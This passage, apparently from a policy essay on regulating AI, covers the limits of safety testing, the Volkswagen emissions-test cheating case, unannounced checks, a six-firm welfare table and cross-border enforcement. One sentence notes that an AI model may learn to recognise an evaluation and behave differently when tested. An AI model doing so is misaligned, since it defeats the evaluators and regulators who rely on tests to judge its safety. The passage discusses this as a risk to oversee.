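Inspectors need more tests to check for rarer failures. If 300 independent attempts to defeat a filter all fail, testers can be 95% confident that it lets through fewer than 1 in 100. Showing with the same confidence that it lets through fewer than 1 in a million would take about three million failed attempts. Criminals also look for tricks that the testers didn't think of, so even a perfect result applies only to the kinds of attack in the test.

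When a catastrophe has never happened, assessors have no past failures to count. They would have to rely on judgement to decide whether a company is below 1% existential risk a month, and two honest teams might estimate 0.1% and 5%. The company would then have a strong incentive to hire the team with the lower estimate.

Products can also behave differently when they are being tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model may learn to recognise an evaluation without anyone intending it.

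The EU responded by adding emissions tests on real roads. The equivalent for AI would combine laboratory tests with unannounced checks, monitoring after release and mandatory incident reports. The FRONTIER Act would let verifiers see a developer's unredacted records at any time, which would help them find problems that a scheduled test missed. For dangers that no test can measure, a government can use a proxy that is harder to dispute, such as the AI Futures Project's quota for computing power.

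### Companies beyond the border

A national target leaves out foreign developers, but it can still do more good than a worldwide agreement among firms. The table shows what happens in the six-firm model if a government requires 20 units of effort from the firms it can reach and the others stay at 1. For comparison, a perfect agreement among all six firms yields a total welfare of 612.

| Firms bound by the target | Total effort | Total welfare |
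|---|---|---|
| 6 | 120 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 82 | 839 |
| 3 | 63 | 658.5 |
| 2 | 44 | 478 |

A government that reaches only half of the firms therefore does slightly better than the perfect agreement, provided each firm's effort prevents harm on its own and criminals don't switch to an unregulated model. It does much worse if one reckless developer can endanger everyone, as in Polborn's model. In that case, a strict American limit might make American companies lose their lead without making anyone safer.

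A large market can extend its rules abroad by making them a condition of sale. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, so foreign developers who want European customers have a strong reason to comply. Such rules have little effect on a model that a company uses only internally, or on one whose weights a gang can download from another country.

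Private regulators could help with cross-border trade. Hadfield and Clark suggest that these regulators could obtain licences in several countries and adapt their services to each country's goals. Governments could also recognise one another's checks, so that developers don't have to repeat the same test in every country. But this requires governments to want roughly the same outcome, and Rubio-Licht expects it to be hard to bring Chinese labs into any common system. Musk has proposed that American developers and three or four leading Chinese ones test each other's models before release. Even if the developers agreed, only their governments could stop a company from releasing a model that failed.
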